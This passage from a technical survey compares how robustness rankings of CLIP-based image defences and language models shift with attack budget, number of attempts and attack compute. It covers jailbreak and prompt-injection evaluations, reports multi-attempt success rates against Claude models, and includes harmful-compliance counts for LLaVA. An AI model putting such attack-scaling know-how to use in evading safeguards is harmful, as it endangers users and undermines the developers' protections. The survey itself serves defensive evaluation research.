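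Most of these swaps are between networks trained at different budgets, as with CIFAR-10 classifiers. FARE and TeCoA trained at 2/255 also swap places in OpenFlamingo, where FARE scores higher on clean images (51.4 against 46.4) but loses more of its score under attack. FARE trained at 4/255 leads everywhere except in OpenFlamingo at 2/255. Its half-point lead in classification at 4/255 is weak evidence because nearly all of it comes from one two-class medical dataset. FARE scores about 50% on that dataset with or without an attack, as would a model that always gave the same answer.

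The order is steadier when all the networks are trained at the same perturbation budget. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with four methods at 4/255 and attacked them at 2/255 and 4/255. On average, their own method, DAFT, came first and FARE second at both budgets in classification, captioning and question answering. The only swap was in classification, between TeCoA and PMG-AFT, which penalises drift from the original CLIP, and the two were less than half a point apart at both budgets.

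In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results with a larger swap between the same two methods. They trained five methods at 1/255 and attacked them with PGD at four budgets. PMG-AFT scored 39.7% against TeCoA's 38.9% at 1/255, but 23.4% against 25.4% at 2/255, where it fell from third place to last. When they retrained both methods for each larger budget, PMG-AFT stayed ahead, with 17.0% against 14.8% at 4/255. The swap is therefore little help in choosing between the methods when the attacker's budget is known in advance.

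The crossing point also varies between studies. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, trained their own versions of the same two methods at 1/255. Under AutoAttack, PMG-AFT was still slightly ahead at 2/255 and fell behind only at 4/255, with 2.3% accuracy against 2.5%. So few images are still classified correctly at 4/255 that the order hardly matters.

The choice of attack can matter more than the budget. In the same tests, the TGA-ZSR method scored 37.9% under PGD at 1/255, the second-best result, but only 0.1% under AutoAttack. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) also ranks TGA-ZSR (7.1%) above PMG-AFT (6.5%) and TeCoA (2.3%) at 4/255, but it used PGD for this comparison, and the order could easily reverse under AutoAttack.

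### Image budgets above 4/255

One reversal occurs between 4/255 and 8/255 in *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), which compares image networks inside LLaVA on three sets of questions about pictures. Sim-CLIP, another fine-tuned CLIP, leads FARE 38.2% to 35.0% at 2/255 and 32.9% to 32.2% at 4/255, but trails it 26.2% to 28.0% at 8/255. The best network in the comparison is well ahead of both at all three budgets.

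Defences can also be indistinguishable at a small budget. Some attacks try to make a chat model produce an exact sentence chosen by the attacker. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, these attacks never succeeded against any of the four robust networks at 2/255. At 4/255, they still failed against the two networks trained at that budget, but against the two trained at 2/255 they succeeded in 5 of 150 trials for TeCoA and 3 of 150 for FARE. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), every robust version of LLaVA resisted such attacks at 4/255, but at 16/255 their results differed, and a version trained at 8/255 did best.

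Schlarmann and colleagues also tested images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests, at up to 64/255. These are the numbers of harmful prompts, out of 40, that succeeded:

| Image network | No perturbation | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

The original CLIP produces the fewest harmful answers without a perturbation and by far the most with one. The counts for TeCoA and FARE never differ by more than two prompts, so their order means little. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

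### Defences that act only at test time

Test-time defences leave CLIP's weights alone and try to undo the attack on each image as it arrives. Their rankings change a great deal. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, report these average accuracies over 12 datasets under ten-step PGD:

| Defence | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReACT-CLIP | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |
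| SS-TPT | 55.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% | 13.1% |
| Defend-CLIP | 47.4% | 46.9% | 28.1% | 10.6% |
| DOC | 43.7% | 32.4% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| TTC | 32.4% | 23.3% | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| MAC | 23.7% | 33.3% | 19.0% | 8.8% |

SS-TPT and Defend-CLIP swap places twice. DOC leads MAC by 20 points at 1/255 and trails it by nine at 8/255.

But these figures aren't robust accuracies, because the attacker didn't know about the defence and built every perturbation against undefended CLIP. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, yet MAC gains almost ten points between 1/255 and 4/255, and ReACT-CLIP gains 2.5. MAC's robust accuracy at 4/255 is therefore at most 23.7%, which would remove nearly all of its ten-point lead over TTC at that budget.

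ReACT-CLIP's flat curve follows from how it detects and corrects attacks. It adds weak noise and then stronger noise to the image, and measures how much further the stronger noise moves CLIP's output. A large relative increase suggests a strong attack, so the defence chooses a higher noise level, averages the outputs for ten copies of the image with that noise, and moves the original output past that average to a point equally far on the other side. Larger perturbations are easier to detect, and the defence catches 93.2% of attacked images at 1/255 and 99.8% at 4/255. Malik and colleagues' results, including their AutoAttack figures, don't cover an attacker who knows about the noise test and tries to avoid triggering it, because their perturbations target undefended CLIP.

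In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) introduce TTC, which perturbs the incoming image again to push CLIP's output away from where the attacker left it. They report 39.2% accuracy under attack at 1/255 and 20.6% at 4/255, but they use two correction steps in the first test and five in the second. As with Hou and Liu's network, a real defender would have to guess the right setting. They also accept that an attack designed around such a defence may get past it.

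### What replaces the budget in text

Two kinds of attack on language models matter here. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. Evaluators limit the attacker in three main ways:

- Length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the attacker may add or change. It resembles ℓ0, which counts changes and ignores their size. One added "not" can reverse a sentence, so a small count doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. For jailbreaks this matters less, because the right response to a harmful request is usually still a refusal however much text surrounds it.
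- The number of attempts is how often the attacker may try.
- Attack compute is how much calculation the attacker may spend on the search.

Limits on attempts and compute restrict the search for an attack, while ε restricts the size of the perturbation. An attack that misses a harmful perturbation within ε overestimates the model's robustness, but when attempts are limited, such misses are part of what the evaluator measures. A margin measured in attempts therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, because a better attacker needs fewer attempts.

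### Training on short strings against long ones

Training a language model against long added strings is expensive. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) presents evidence that short ones can be enough. To defend against added strings of length M, it suffices to train on strings whose length is proportional to √M. The proof covers a simplified model, a linear transformer, for which a bound on the error grows with

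$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

In experiments on real language models, attack success also rose with this ratio. If an attacker's strings become four times as long, doubling the length of the training strings keeps the ratio the same. A model trained on 10-token strings and attacked with 100-token strings has a ratio of 1, as does a model trained on 20 tokens and attacked with 400. The ratio alone doesn't give the success rate in either case.

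Image classifiers show no comparable saving, since their best training budget was usually at least close to the attacker's.

If attack success depended only on this ratio, two models trained on different lengths would keep the same ranking at every attack length, because the one trained on longer strings would always have the lower ratio. A correlation doesn't guarantee this for real models. The correlation also covers only one training method, and whether different defences change rank as the added text gets longer appears to be untested.

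### One attempt or a hundred

Systems can rank differently depending on whether attack success is measured after one attempt or after many. Suppose each attempt against system A has a 5% chance of success in every scenario, while attacks on system B always succeed in 10% of scenarios and never in the rest. After one attempt, A looks safer, with an attack success rate of 5% against B's 10%. A's rate rises to 14% after three attempts and 99% after 100, while B's stays at 10%.

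Real models lie between these extremes. In late 2025, the security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the figures would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to break than others, or later attempts must have repeated earlier failures. Either way, the success rate after 100 attempts can't be reliably predicted from the rate after one.

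Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat cites results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety document published with the model). Without extra safeguards, attacks on a version operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding environment, it was zero even after 200 attempts.

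These results show that attack success rates rise with the number of attempts, but not whether the models' ranking changes. Opus 4.5 did better than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, whose rates reached as high as 92%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 after 15 attempts, by 2.0% to 5.5%, but results at one number of attempts can't show whether the ranking changes. Developers' own documents don't provide enough data to check this across companies. VentureBeat's comparison of documents from 2026 found that Anthropic gave rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt injection results. Meta used a public test but didn't show how success grew with repeated attempts.

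### Attack compute and model size

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that attack success rises smoothly with the compute used for the attack, for both undefended and adversarially trained models. Larger models without safety training were sometimes more robust than smaller ones, but not reliably. When attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker gained an advantage, but it shrank as models grew. Very large adversarially trained models might therefore eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

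During adversarial training, larger models learned more from each example but less from each unit of compute. A larger model may therefore rank above a smaller one when both train on the same number of examples, but below it when both get the same compute.

The ranking of models can also depend on whether the attacker's budget is measured in steps or in compute. One attack step takes roughly 14 times as much compute against a model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. If both models fail after the same number of steps, they look equally robust by steps, but the larger looks roughly 14 times as robust by compute. Changing the unit stretches each model's curve by a different factor, so it can make two curves cross or stop them from crossing, just as changing the norm can for linear classifiers.

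*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots attack success against compute for Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Attacking the larger models took more compute, but their resistance to jailbreaks didn't improve to match, and the benefit of size depended on the type of attack. Few studies have tested whether the ranking of defences for the same language model changes as attack compute grows.
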